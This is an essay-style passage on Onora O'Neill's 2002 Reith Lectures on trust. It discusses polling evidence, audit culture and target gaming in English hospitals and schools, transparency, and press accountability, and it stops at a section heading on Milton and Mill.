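# Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures, "A Question of Trust"

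## The five lectures and the claim that Britain had lost trust

*A Question of Trust* is a series of five radio lectures that the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave on the BBC in the spring of 2002. They were that year's Reith Lectures, a series that the BBC began in 1948 and named after its first director-general, John Reith. Bertrand Russell gave the first set. The BBC usually invites one prominent figure a year to speak to a general audience about a topic of current concern. Cambridge University Press published O'Neill's lectures as a short book by the summer.

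O'Neill was sixty and belonged to several of the institutions she was about to discuss. She had written her doctorate at Harvard under the political philosopher John Rawls, and her main work was on the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who held, roughly, that people should act only on principles everyone could adopt. The programme notes to BBC Radio 4's *Trust and Terror* list her posts. She had chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and now chaired the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research. She had sat in the House of Lords since 1999 as a crossbencher, a member with no party. She had also been Principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, since 1992, so she was helping to run a university when she complained about what inspectors do to universities.

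A run of scandals prompted the lectures. BBC Radio 4's *Trust*, a later interview programme with O'Neill, lists several: the collapse of the American energy company Enron, sleaze among politicians, the foot and mouth epidemic on British farms, the deaths of babies after heart surgery in Bristol, and the failure of the insurer Equitable Life. O'Neill also mentions Harold Shipman, the family doctor convicted of murdering his patients. Many commentators concluded that the public had stopped trusting its professions and institutions, and was right to. O'Neill doubted both parts of this claim, known as the "crisis of trust". She thought Britain had a "culture of suspicion", in which people habitually say they mistrust others but still rely on them.

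Most of O'Neill's argument depends on two terms, trust and trustworthiness. In these lectures, trust means relying on another's word or undertaking without a guarantee that they will keep it. Trustworthiness means the qualities in a person or institution that make such trust well placed. Either can exist without the other. A swindler is trusted without deserving it, while O'Neill compares conscientious professionals to Cassandra, the prophetess of Troy who told the truth but was not believed.

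In the first lecture, "Spreading Suspicion", O'Neill examines the evidence for a crisis of trust. In the third, "Called to Account", she argues that the audits and targets meant to restore trust damage the work they check. She proposes "intelligent accountability" instead. The fourth, "Trust and Transparency", argues that deception harms trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing more information helps little if nobody can check it. In the last, "Licence to Deceive", she turns to the press and asks why newspapers don't have to meet the demands they make of everyone else.

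The second lecture, "Trust and Terror", differs somewhat from the others because it concerns places where trust really has broken down. O'Neill gave it seven months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She argues that trust is often reciprocal. When one side keeps its word, the other has reason to do the same, and a virtuous spiral begins. Betrayal starts a vicious spiral, which violence and intimidation can drive down until no trust remains. The usual remedy for injustice in such conditions is to proclaim human rights, but O'Neill thought this was a mistake because it starts with rights rather than duties. Mary Warnock (2002) explains the reasoning in *New cynics will never flourish*, a review of the lectures and of O'Neill's companion book on bioethics. In the book, O'Neill argues that if one person has a right, somebody else must have an obligation to secure it or not to obstruct it.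 This differs from the common claim that whoever has rights must also have duties. On her view, a right to healthcare is undefined unless it identifies the doctor, hospital or ministry that must provide it. So a declaration of rights changes little where gunmen keep judges and police from their duties. In the lectures, O'Neill adds that people who see themselves only as holders of rights will wait for others to act, whereas active citizens take their duties seriously even under threat, including the duty to reject slogans and half-truths.

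She has kept to this view. In an interview with Matthew Reisz (2020), in *Onora O'Neill*, she complained that people now ask "What do I get?" where an older European tradition asked "What do I do?" She objected that rights had come to stand for the whole of ethics, but she was not against rights themselves, having chaired Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission from 2012 to 2016.

### The case against a crisis

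In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from the lectures, O'Neill (2002) starts her argument about Britain from the general premise that nobody can have a guarantee that everyone will keep trust. Auditors check the accounts, but somebody has to trust the auditors, and the same is true of examiners and the police. Each safeguard depends on another person's honesty, and where people have proof they don't need trust. People will therefore always trust some of the wrong people, so a string of betrayals, however shocking, cannot show by itself that a society has entered a crisis.

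The usual evidence that Britain had lost trust came from opinion polls, which asked a sample of the public whether they trusted doctors, judges, ministers and other groups. O'Neill thinks this question is too blunt for the judgements people make. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, or her doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack. A respondent has to combine these judgements into one answer. Newspapers then tend to print the most dramatic figure and leave out the professions that scored well.

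This is a fair objection to reading much into any single score, but it is weaker against a trend. If pollsters ask the same question for decades, people presumably average in much the same way each time, so a steep fall would still need explaining.

O'Neill then compares what people say with what they do. Nearly everyone in Britain drinks the water that water companies supply, eats supermarket food, takes manufactured medicines and shares the roads with bad drivers. People who say they mistrust hospital consultants still want their operations, and are cross when the hospital postpones them. She asks whether people would behave this way if they were as mistrustful as they tell pollsters they are.

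O'Neill concedes that people might rely on institutions they don't trust if they had no option. People cannot opt out of public goods or public harms, and she thinks that what they do when they lack a choice is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust, so the only evidence left in such cases is what they say.

The last step concerns the second half of the crisis claim, that institutions have come to deserve less trust. Testing this would require a measure of how trustworthy they used to be, and none exists. Old newspapers are full of failures and abuses too, and others never came to light. Since nobody knows how much misconduct goes undetected in any period, nobody can compare two periods with confidence. Repeating the claim does not add evidence for it. When people tell pollsters that they do not trust and the media report it, O'Neill compares the report to an echo, which does not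 prove the words it repeats.

### Relying without trusting

The weak point in O'Neill's argument is the step from conduct to trust. The philosopher Annette Baier had argued in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that relying on people is not the same as trusting them. For Baier, trust involves counting on another's goodwill, so a failure is a betrayal and not merely a disappointment. Her example is Kant, whose neighbours used his punctual habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. By the same reasoning, a household can drink tap water every day without trusting the water company.

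O'Neill considers a version of this objection, that perhaps people simply have to rely on institutions they do not really trust. She answers with cases in which they have an alternative. Those who seriously mistrust tap water can buy bottled water, boil tap water or use purification tablets, and people do so where supplies are truly doubtful. Those who mistrust the drug companies can turn to alternative remedies, and some do, though not many. When people have such alternatives, we can see whether they "put their money where they put their mouths", and mostly they do not. She concludes that if professed mistrust is unreliable where conduct can test it, there is little reason to believe it where people have no alternative.

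The reply partly works, because it shows that much professed mistrust is shallow: people often don't act on it even when doing so would take only a little money or trouble. But drinking tap water shows only that the drinker expects not to fall ill. The same person may think that the water company lies about its leaks and profits, and may be relying less on the company than on the inspectors who test the water. O'Neill's remark about teachers and doctors, that people trust the same party in one matter and not in another, also applies here.

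O'Neill also uses her examples inconsistently. She says that conduct proves little where people lack a choice, but then cites people who say they mistrust the police and still call them "when trouble threatens". A burgled householder has nobody else to call, and many patients who need an operation are in much the same position, so by her own rule these cases should not count as evidence for either side.

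The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. If trust is simply reliance without a guarantee, as O'Neill holds, then the water drinker trusts by definition and Baier is describing something richer. But those who spoke of a crisis in 2002 were surely worried about that richer kind of trust too. O'Neill shows that the polls did not prove a crisis, but not that trust was intact. Her wording is mostly careful enough to avoid claiming that it was. She writes that the crisis "may be more a matter of what we tell inquisitive pollsters".

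### What people have told the pollsters since 1983

A much longer run of answers is now available in Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), the latest edition of a British survey that began in 1983. In each edition, interviewers ask about 1,000 adults whether they generally trust various kinds of people to tell the truth. For the latest, they telephoned 1,022 people aged 16 and over between 5 and 11 November 2025. Before 2020 they asked in person, except in 2013. People may answer differently on the phone, so small differences between the in-person and telephone results mean little.

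| Group | First score | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians generally | 18% (1983) | 9% |
| Government ministers | 16% (1983) | 14% |
| Police | 61% (1983) | 51% |
| Clergy and priests | 85% (1983) | 55% |
| Television newsreaders | 63% (1983) | 45% |
| Civil servants | 25% (1983) | 52% |
| Journalists | 19% (1983) | 26% |
| Professors | 70% (1993) | 82% |
| Scientists | 63% (1997) | 81% |

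These figures show no general collapse. Nurses score 92%, doctors 85%, teachers 82% and judges 78%. Politicians score 9%, which equals their worst result, but they also did badly in 1983, and their best result was 23%, in 1999. The clergy's score has fallen thirty points in four decades, while that of civil servants has more than doubled.

The record for the period O'Neill was discussing supports her, perhaps more strongly than she realised. She granted that there was good evidence that people *said* they trusted less, but for several important groups even that evidence was lacking. Trust in the police stayed between 58% and 66% from 1983 until 2014, and trust in civil servants had risen from 25% into the forties by the time of the lectures.

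Recent figures fit O'Neill's argument less well. Trust in the police to tell the truth rose to 76% in 2019 and has since dropped to 51%, the lowest on record. Eleven points of that fall came in the year to November 2025, and the change in survey method cannot explain them because Ipsos polled by telephone in both years. Trust in local councillors fell ten points in the same year. People's behaviour cannot show whether this is a culture of suspicion or a real loss of trust, because nobody can switch to another police force. But anyone who dismisses all such survey answers as mere talk has to explain why answers about the police became so much more negative while trust in doctors fell by only three points.

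Trust also varies by political party. Ipsos (2025) puts the average score across all 28 groups in the survey at 62% among Labour supporters, 59% among Conservatives, 51% among Greens and 44% among supporters of Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Even Reform supporters trust some groups far more than others, with 76% trusting doctors to tell the truth and 4% trusting government ministers.

Other democracies show a similar split between trust in politicians and trust in public services. Political scientists have pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, covering 5.3 million respondents and the years 1958 to 2019. They reduced every answer to trust or no trust and estimated trends for the democracies from 1990 onwards. Trust in parliaments fell by about 8 percentage points over the 29 years, and trust in governments by about 7. Trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the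 civil service by about 5, while trust in the courts showed no clear trend. A second statistical method gives a fall of 18 points for parliaments, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but both methods show a fall. In Britain the decline is clear for government and less certain for parliament.

So someone who says today that people have lost trust in their representatives has good evidence, at least about what people say. The surveys do not support the broader claim, common in the crisis talk of 2002, that people have lost trust in professions and public services in general. Neither set of figures shows whether any of these groups deserves the trust it gets, and the missing baseline is as much a problem now as it was then.

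### How reviewers and O'Neill herself took it up

Warnock, a philosopher and fellow crossbencher, admired the lectures but drew a darker conclusion from the evidence O'Neill found reassuring. People trust professionals "perforce", she wrote, since anyone with appendicitis has to go to a surgeon. But it is uneasy to depend on people one only half believes, and a society that does so for long will become one of cynics, who "in the end may be ungovernable". This objection is stronger than the one about tap water because it fully accepts O'Neill's description of people who keep relying on others while voicing suspicion of them. Warnock argues that this combination is itself harmful, even if there is no crisis of trust behind it. O'Neill, too, thought the culture of suspicion sapped morale.

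Berel Dov Lerner's review of the book, also titled *A Question of Trust* (2002), was more willing to call the distrust unreal. In Lerner's reading, suspicion is fashionable but seldom deep enough to stop people from depending on schools, hospitals and the police, and it is childish to withhold trust until deception is impossible. He describes O'Neill as "dismantling" accountability, which overstates her position, since she wanted a better kind. He correctly observes that she offers no specific plan for reforming the press.

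Eight years after the lectures, O'Neill returned to Radio 4 to discuss them with the presenter Edward Stourton, while the philosopher John Haldane commented on her arguments and challenged them. There had been many new scandals and a financial crisis since the lectures, yet BBC Radio 4 said levels of trust had stayed "remarkably consistent". The Ipsos figures give that some support, since government ministers had their best score ever, 25%, in 2008. O'Neill's emphasis had shifted, however. She now argued that the public debate about rebuilding trust missed the point, because what matters is whether people and institutions are trustworthy, and that a campaign to raise trust in a profession does little to help anyone decide whom to believe.

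In 2020 she partly revised her diagnosis. She told Reisz there was "probably more evidence for a crisis of trust" than in 2002, because so much communication now passed through digital intermediaries and careful targeting could make invented claims seem plausible. She still thought talk of a "post-truth" age was overdone, arguing that nobody would ask a stranger for directions without expecting an honest answer. Her concession was about digital media in 2020, so it is not evidence of what she thought in 2002.

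Some people now remember O'Neill as having announced the crisis of trust that she questioned in the lectures. The journalist Gavin Esler wrote in The National (2026) that she had foreseen today's loss of trust in institutions, and that her "prediction of a crisis of trust" had come true. His evidence includes a survey in which seven in ten people said they were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone with different values, backgrounds or sources of information. O'Neill had warned against taking this sort of professed mistrust at face value. But the memory has some basis. Near the end of the lectures, she said that the intrusive methods Britain had adopted against a supposed crisis might, "if things go badly", bring on a genuine one. She had in mind the new regimes of audit, targets and compulsory openness.

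## Audit, targets and intelligent accountability

The regimes O'Neill feared had developed over about twenty years, under both Conservative and Labour governments. In the third lecture, "Called to Account", she said that central planning might have failed in the Soviet Union but was "alive and well in Britain today". She described how staff in schools, hospitals, universities and police forces had to follow detailed procedures, keep detailed records and hit numerical targets. League tables then ranked their institutions, and funding often depended on the rankings.

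She called this the "audit explosion", a term she borrowed from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. Power used it as the title of a 1994 pamphlet and developed the idea in a book, *The Audit Society*. He wrote about how methods from financial auditing spread to work such as surgery and teaching. An outside auditor cannot easily judge an operation or a lesson, so auditors tend to check whether the organisation has a system for checking itself. The organisation then arranges its work to produce the records the auditors need.

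O'Neill complained that the new checks pushed aside older and better ones. British universities had long relied on external examiners, academics from elsewhere who review a department's marking. These examiners lost influence once central assessments of teaching began. Managers also had to answer for results they could do little about. Hospital trusts could not choose their patients, and head teachers could not expel pupils likely to lower the school's ranking.

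### How a target can damage the work

O'Neill argues that good teaching and good policing are hard to measure, so officials use performance indicators, numbers that stand in for the quality of the work, and choose them partly because they are easy to collect. She says nobody seriously thinks that exam passes are the only evidence of good teaching. But once funding and reputation depend on the number, staff have a reason to improve it even when the work suffers. O'Neill insists that these perverse incentives are "real incentives". A school may choose an easier exam with a worse syllabus, and lecturers may publish too early because they need to for their department's research rating.

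She also mentions hospitals that can shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on certain procedures. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its list, of whom 800 need a minor operation lasting one hour and 200 need a major one lasting four. The surgeons have 800 hours before officials next count the list, and nobody new joins it. Treating the major cases first would cut the list to 800, while treating the minor ones first would cut it to 200. If the target is to halve the list, the hospital therefore has a strong incentive to leave its sickest patients waiting, because it will fail if it treats them first.

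Something similar had already happened in the health service in the early 1990s, when the government judged health authorities by how much treatment they bought per pound. In *Take aim at NHS targets*, Mathieson quotes John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health think tank, who remembered some authorities concentrating on the procedures that raised that ratio most, as well as "straight lying".

O'Neill argues that this also damages trust, because the public sees professionals pursuing targets and thinks worse of them, although the government required them to do it. Professionals also spend more time recording what they do, to protect themselves against complaints, and less time with patients and pupils. The claim about trust is the least supported part of her argument. It is plausible that people resent a doctor who seems to be watching a target, but O'Neill offers no evidence that this is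 why they say they mistrust doctors.

O'Neill also argues that the system makes professionals answerable to the wrong people. Ministers justified league tables and complaints procedures as accountability to the public, but she thought the real demands came from regulators, government departments and funders. This claim is too strong for schools. *School Accountability in England* (Acquah, 2013) describes two main forms, "market" accountability, which works through parents' choice of school, and "hierarchical" accountability to the authorities. A head who loses pupils to a nearby school is in some sense answering to parents. Still, both forms rely heavily on exam data, so parents choose schools using the same numbers that the authorities use.

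O'Neill's other criticism is that some targets contradict each other. Universities would soon have to admit half of each age group and also maintain their standards. They had to judge applicants fairly on ability and promise but also admit a more socially representative intake, and a fair process might not produce one. Hospitals had to put emergencies first but were criticised for postponing routine operations. O'Neill calls such demands incoherent, which is a little strong, since she says herself that a hospital with enough spare beds and staff could meet both demands. The government had not paid for that spare capacity.

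### What she proposed instead

O'Neill wanted to hold professionals accountable in a less harmful way, which she called "intelligent accountability" and sketched only briefly. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their tasks. They would still report on their finances and other matters, but the reports would not be wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed, since much of what matters is hard to measure. Professionals would account for their successes and failures to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. O'Neill did not say who would appoint these judges, or what would happen to a hospital they found to be bad.

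O'Neill (2005) later added some detail in *Assessment, Public Accountability and Trust*, a draft lecture for the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment. It points out that accountability is "second-order". An examiner marks a pupil's work, and somebody else then uses the marks to judge the teacher or the school. Marks that suit the first purpose may not suit the second. Adding up grades also assumes a common unit, and she saw little evidence that an A in one subject was worth an A in another. She called such numbers bogus. They encouraged schools to put extra effort into pupils just below the pass mark that counted, and encouraged pupils to avoid hard subjects. When modern languages became optional at GCSE, the exams taken at about sixteen, entries from state schools fell.

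O'Neill doubted that anyone could fix this by finding better indicators, because each new one was likely to have perverse effects of its own. *Incentives and ignorance in qualifications, assessment, and accountability* (2014) similarly argues that England's national assessments are not fit for all the purposes people want them to serve. Its milder remedy is to require exam boards to state the purposes of each assessment and give evidence that it serves them.

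In March 2009, after the banking crash, O'Neill gave a talk at Gresham College in London called *What makes a Good Auditor*, in which she separated two purposes of accountability. It should give institutions a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whether to trust them. A system can do one without the other. For example, a long consent form may protect a hospital from being sued while telling the patient nothing she can understand.

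This added a demand that was much less prominent in 2002, that the public be able to use experts' verdicts as well as that the verdicts be sound. Meeting it is hard, but league tables do well on public use because anyone can read them. In the 2005 lecture O'Neill recalls asking a local journalist what the merit of school league tables was. The journalist replied that without them nobody could be sure their children were at a better school than other people's children. O'Neill thought this was about right, because a ranking shows only which school comes out ahead, and both may be bad. At Gresham she declined to discuss how to improve accountability, saying it would differ from one field to another. She returned to the subject in a 2013 article, "Intelligent accountability in education".

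### Targets in English hospitals

A good test of O'Neill's case was already under way when she gave the lectures. In 2000 the government shifted its focus from how many people were on NHS waiting lists to how long they waited. The NHS already had a maximum wait, but managers faced no strong penalty for exceeding it. The government now began to lower the limit and enforce it. An enforced limit prevents the trick in the invented example, because a hospital must treat its longest-waiting patients whatever they need. But a minor case nearing the limit may now go ahead of a more serious recent one. The limit for a planned operation fell in stages from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a piece from the Office of Health Economics, a research body.

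From 2001 the Department of Health also gave English hospitals star ratings, based on about fifty kinds of target. Managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it, so researchers could compare them with England.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) begins with the impressive official results. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

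There was evidence that hospitals and ambulance services gamed their targets. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of their coming through the door. To meet a target of finding emergency patients a bed within twelve hours, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost their sight over two years as a result. In 2004/05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time.

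This is close to what O'Neill had predicted, and Bevan and Hood cite her. They say her argument resembles a well-known economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which people whose rewards depend on the measurable part of a job neglect the rest. But the study cannot show how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. The evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries and spot checks, which found it in between 7% and 33% of the organisations they covered. Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish targets, since the alternatives had failed in their own ways. They recommended proper audits of the data, some unpredictability in what inspectors measure, and more inspection in person, which is close to what O'Neill proposed.

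*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares waits in England and Scotland before and after 2000 to test whether the regime reduced them. Subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England removes anything that affected both countries equally. The share of people on the list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The proportional fall was larger for the longest waits, at about 20% for waits over six months and 60% for waits over a year. The estimated effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for spending, staffing or the population's health.

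This result is harder to attribute to manipulated figures because it also appears in hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check performance. A comparison of England with Wales, where people believed that hospitals missing their targets would get extra money, also found that the English policy cut waits. But Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the threats and publicity that came with them, and their data could not reveal unintended harm elsewhere in a hospital. They also found that figures can mislead without such threats. Scotland's published statistics left out patients with certain administrative codes, who made up 28% of everyone waiting in December 2002. This made it seem that almost no one in Scotland had waited over a year, when many had.

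*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), by the same economists, suggests that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve. OHE (2016) reports that a follow-up to the Scottish comparison found no loss of quality, judged by deaths and readmissions. This is weak evidence against O'Neill. Death and readmission rates would not include an eye patient who went blind at home, and Bevan and Hood regard the crude rates as a reason to investigate a hospital rather than as good measures of its quality.

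Later evidence is less favourable to the targets. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study in which Marques and colleagues examined English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply in those years, but the total time patients waited for hospital care did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer having tests and consultations before they joined the official list.

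O'Neill's account of perverse incentives holds up well against this evidence. Her broader claim, that targets obstruct the real purposes of a profession, fits waiting times less well. She describes indicators as at best surrogates for what really matters, which is true of exam grades. But waiting a year in pain for a hip operation is bad in itself, and shortening that wait is part of a hospital's job.

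### League tables in Wales

Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England kept publishing them. The economists Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared GCSE results in the two countries before and after the change. Results in Wales fell behind those in England by nearly two grades per pupil. Schools that had been in the top quarter of the tables showed no such effect.

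This is fairly good evidence that publishing results raises them, particularly in schools with embarrassing results. It is weaker evidence about education, because the study measures success by exam results, and O'Neill's complaint is that schools can raise these without teaching better. A defender of league tables can reply that employers and colleges look at GCSE grades, so two grades matter to a sixteen-year-old however the school obtained them. To settle whether publishing results improves learning, researchers would need a measure of learning that schools had no incentive to inflate. A wider review by the National Foundation for Educational Research, NFER (2018), covered Wales and five other school systems but found too few large studies to estimate the size of accountability's effects.

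### Polls, professional loyalty and the Capsa affair

O'Neill's first and third lectures seem inconsistent. In the first, she says that expressions of mistrust "come cheap" and are poor evidence of what people really think. In the third, she observes that reports of mistrust have grown as audit has spread, and suggests that Britain may therefore have the wrong kind of accountability. If such reports cannot show a crisis of trust, it is unclear how they can count as evidence against audit.

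O'Neill's best defence is that she was judging the reformers by their own standard. They had offered accountability as the cure for low trust, so they could hardly ignore polls that showed no recovery. The third lecture supports this reading, since she says there that she will judge the revolution in accountability "by the standards that it proposes". This defence is fair, but it shows only that accountability had not restored trust as promised. It does not show that accountability had made things worse, since trust might have fallen further without it.

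The defence works less well for the Gresham lecture. After criticising polls for recording vague attitudes, O'Neill says in her own voice that decades of stricter accountability have resulted in declining trust, which would normally suggest "the wrong remedy". It is also doubtful that trust declined, since the Ipsos series shows no fall in trust in the police or civil servants in the years before the lectures.

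A more practical worry is that experts may protect one another. If professionals are judged by people who have done the same work, many of the judges will be their colleagues or friends. The Bristol heart surgery deaths and the Shipman murders gave people good reason to worry about this. Shipman had killed at least 215 patients over 23 years without other doctors stopping him.

O'Neill can answer that she asked for independent judges, and that numbers were no better at catching these cases. Bevan and Hood point out that neither Bristol's failures nor Shipman's murders would have damaged the star ratings of the institutions concerned. The Bristol unit had not hidden its death rate, and its staff were distressed by what was happening, so an inspector who talked to them might have learned what the statistics alone did not show. Shipman is a harder case for her, because an analysis of old records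 suggests that statistical monitoring would have identified him in 1988, when nobody around him had raised the alarm. Bevan and Hood reply that if he had known about the monitoring, he would probably have kept his killings below the threshold. That may be true, but fewer patients would still have died. It seems best to have experienced people investigate where the numbers suggest a problem. O'Neill's proposal allows for this, but she says little about how to find judges who know a small specialty well and are independent of the people in it.

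Some Cambridge dons made a less serious version of the objection. *In the news* (Baty, 2002), a profile published while the lectures were on the air, reported that these mischievous colleagues thought her well qualified to talk about accountability. She had sat on the university's governing council, which got the blame when Cambridge wasted millions on Capsa, a new accounting system that it introduced badly. Capsa is an example of a self-governing institution failing at ordinary management. Any margin for self-government has to allow for such failures, though this one does not refute anything she said. University staff who had to put up with audits and league tables had an obvious interest in her argument being right, and Baty reported that the lectures were winning fans among them.

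### How schools took up the phrase

Schools took up "intelligent accountability" more eagerly than hospitals did, though often without much of what O'Neill meant by it. In 2003 the Secondary Heads Association, which represented head teachers in England, published a policy paper, *Towards Intelligent Accountability for Schools*. Within a year or so the schools minister, David Miliband, was using the phrase too. *What do they mean...Intelligent Accountability* (2004), a satirical column in the teachers' magazine Tes, defined it as "the opposite of stupid accountability" and quoted Miliband telling a conference that it required performance to be "compared on a like-for-like basis". He was talking about fairer comparisons between schools, which was not what O'Neill had asked for. A year later she argued that new indicators would not solve the problem.

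The Scottish government promised "tough, intelligent accountability" in 2004. In their Edinburgh briefing *Intelligent Accountability*, Cowie and Croxford (2007) asked whether this was a sound-bite or a sea-change. They noted that the policy amounted to international tests, more selective inspection, and pressure on local authorities to keep improving. Schools still received yearly tables comparing their results with those of similar schools. Cowie and Croxford wanted accountability to rest on trust in teachers, with schools largely evaluating themselves and as little outside inspection as possible.

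School self-evaluation also differs from what O'Neill proposed in the lectures, because she asked for judges who were independent of the people they judged. The closest equivalent in England was probably Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, which sends people to watch lessons and write a report. In 2005 she distinguished Ofsted's reports from the league tables, but said they were perhaps less informative than they might be.

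Later writers mostly followed the teachers' version. An article in Tes, *Schools should not have to pick between the interests of their pupils*, called Ofsted's inspections an improvement on some earlier models and urged schools to take more control through self-review, with other schools checking their judgements. The education writer David Didau used "intelligent accountability" as the title of a 2019 book and applied it to how heads manage their staff. He approves of visiting lessons with an open mind to look for things to praise and find out what support teachers need.

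## Transparency, deception and the freedom of the press

Besides audits and targets, a favourite remedy for mistrust in Britain in 2002 was publishing information. Government departments, research councils and charities were putting their minutes, accounts and policies online. In the fourth lecture, "Trust and Transparency", O'Neill remarked that no information about institutions seemed too boring to publish. If openness produced trust, Britain should have had plenty of it. O'Neill thought the reformers were wrong to focus on secrecy. Transparency gets rid of secrecy, but deception does the real damage to trust, and an institution can publish a great deal and still deceive people.

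O'Neill counts only deliberate misleading as deception, so a passer-by who gives a stranger the wrong directions in good faith hasn't deceived anyone. She objects that deceivers exempt themselves from a duty they rely on everyone else to keep. Secrecy often involves no deception. Relatives trust one another without disclosing their finances or love lives, and patients speak freely to doctors partly because doctors keep confidences.

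She also thought that publication could make things worse. Few people have the time or training to sort through large numbers of documents. People who know that the public will read their words may write evasively, as when a head teacher writes a reference too bland to be useful to an employer. When people copy and reword a claim, readers may be unable to find out who first made it, let alone whether that person was lying.

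These are good reasons to doubt that publishing more always helps, but they don't show that transparency has reduced trust. O'Neill observes that mistrust seemed to grow in the same years as openness, but this argument is no stronger here than it was against audit.

### Tracing a claim to its source

O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim or promise to a particular source and run some checks on that source. Her example is Socrates, who talked to people in the streets of Athens but wrote nothing, because written texts circulate without their author there to answer questions. In conversation, a listener can ask what the speaker meant and see over time whether the speaker's claims hold up, but print, broadcasting and the internet mostly carry words one way. Counting sources does not help either, because ten newspapers that have copied one press release are no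 better evidence than the press release.

O'Neill later called information of the right kind "assessable". In *Freedom of the press cannot be unrestricted*, an extract from a lecture for the British Academy's centenary, she held that people who communicate must ensure that their audience can understand what they say and has some way of testing it. The philosopher Neil Manson gave an example at the Leveson Inquiry, the public inquiry into the British press at which O'Neill also testified (*Afternoon Hearing on 16 July 2012*). A newspaper reports that the risk of some cancer has doubled, but leaves out how small the risk was originally. If it rose from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the headline is true and anyone can understand it, but readers cannot tell from it whether to worry.

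O'Neill admits that all this is demanding. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child cannot repeat the medical trials, so they have to rely on an expert and judge the expert instead.

### Why informed consent needs trust first

O'Neill thinks informed consent in medicine cannot solve this problem by reducing patients' need to trust their doctors, because consent itself depends on trust. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 2% risk of death. The patient can't check the figure herself. To use it, she must already trust the surgeon, another doctor she asks, or whoever compiled the hospital's records. Her consent expresses that trust, so it cannot be the basis for it.

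O'Neill also rejects the usual reason for valuing consent, that it protects individual autonomy. Some people take autonomy to mean choosing spontaneously and others choosing deliberately, but consent matters just as much when a choice is timid or thoughtless. She thinks consent matters because it shows that nobody deceived or coerced the person choosing. It matters for the same reason when someone buys apples or gets a haircut, and trust ends quickly if the apples are rotten or the barber imposes a Mohican.

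At one point O'Neill says that informed consent "can provide a basis for trust", as long as people can check what they are told. This seems to contradict the rest of her argument, but the claims are consistent if consent gradually builds on trust that already exists. A patient who starts with a little trust asks questions, then trusts the surgeon more or less depending on the answers.

### Lies that disclosure has exposed

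The case for transparency is stronger than the fourth lecture suggests, as one of O'Neill's own examples shows. Her list of deceivers includes the Soviet historians who blamed Germany for the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn. Secrecy kept that lie going for nearly half a century, until Moscow admitted responsibility in 1990. Two years later, the Russian government released the order for the killings, signed by Stalin.

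Britain had a smaller case in 2009. Campaigners had used the Freedom of Information Act to demand details of MPs' expenses, and the High Court had ruled in their favour. While the House of Commons was preparing a version with the addresses blacked out, the Daily Telegraph obtained a leaked copy of the full files. Some MPs had claimed for mortgages they had already paid off, and the officials who handled the claims had approved them. Several politicians went to prison.

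O'Neill's view allows for such cases, since she says that some kinds of transparency may indirectly reduce deception, though openness is not a "sure-fire remedy" even where people have already lied. But she says little about deterrence. An MP who expects voters to read an expenses claim has a reason not to invent one, even though the same expectation of publicity makes a head teacher evasive when writing a reference. A receipt is harder to fudge than a reference, so the effect of publicity depends a lot on what is published.

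By 2013 O'Neill was more explicit about where disclosure helps. In *Power and publication*, an interview in King's Review that year, she saw very good arguments for making people declare their interests, and recommended "intelligent openness", which means publishing material that the intended audience can find, follow and assess. The expenses files met that standard only after reporters had worked through them. Most of the public relies on journalists to sort information, and O'Neill had said more generally in 2002 that openness does little for trust unless people already trust those who do the sorting.

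### Newspapers and their readers

In the last lecture, "Licence to Deceive", O'Neill complains that newspapers were preoccupied with everyone else's untrustworthiness but, unlike broadcasters, had no regulator and were largely unaccountable beyond company law and accounting rules. She grants that some reporting was excellent, but says newspapers did not have to show their evidence, so readers could not easily tell good reporting from smears, misleading headlines and recycled speculation. Most citizens, unlike the privileged, could not check a story against other sources. Warnock noticed that O'Neill kept her harshest language for newspapers, and summarised her position as the view that a free press is good only insofar as it informs people and makes debate possible.

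Journalists were divided over this sort of criticism. O'Neill told King's Review that when she began writing about press freedom, in about 2001, people treated it as a dusty, settled subject. But she said that the journalists John Lloyd and Andrew Marr were extremely worried about the growth of scandal and innuendo and the mixing of news with comment. By contrast, Paul Dacre, the editor of the Daily Mail, told the Leveson Inquiry in 2011 that people who wanted regulation to protect privacy were in thrall to an establishment that hated mass-selling papers. O'Neill thought he offered little argument for this. Even if he was right about his critics' motives, that would not show that readers could assess what they read in his paper.

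### Milton, Mill and the speech of companies

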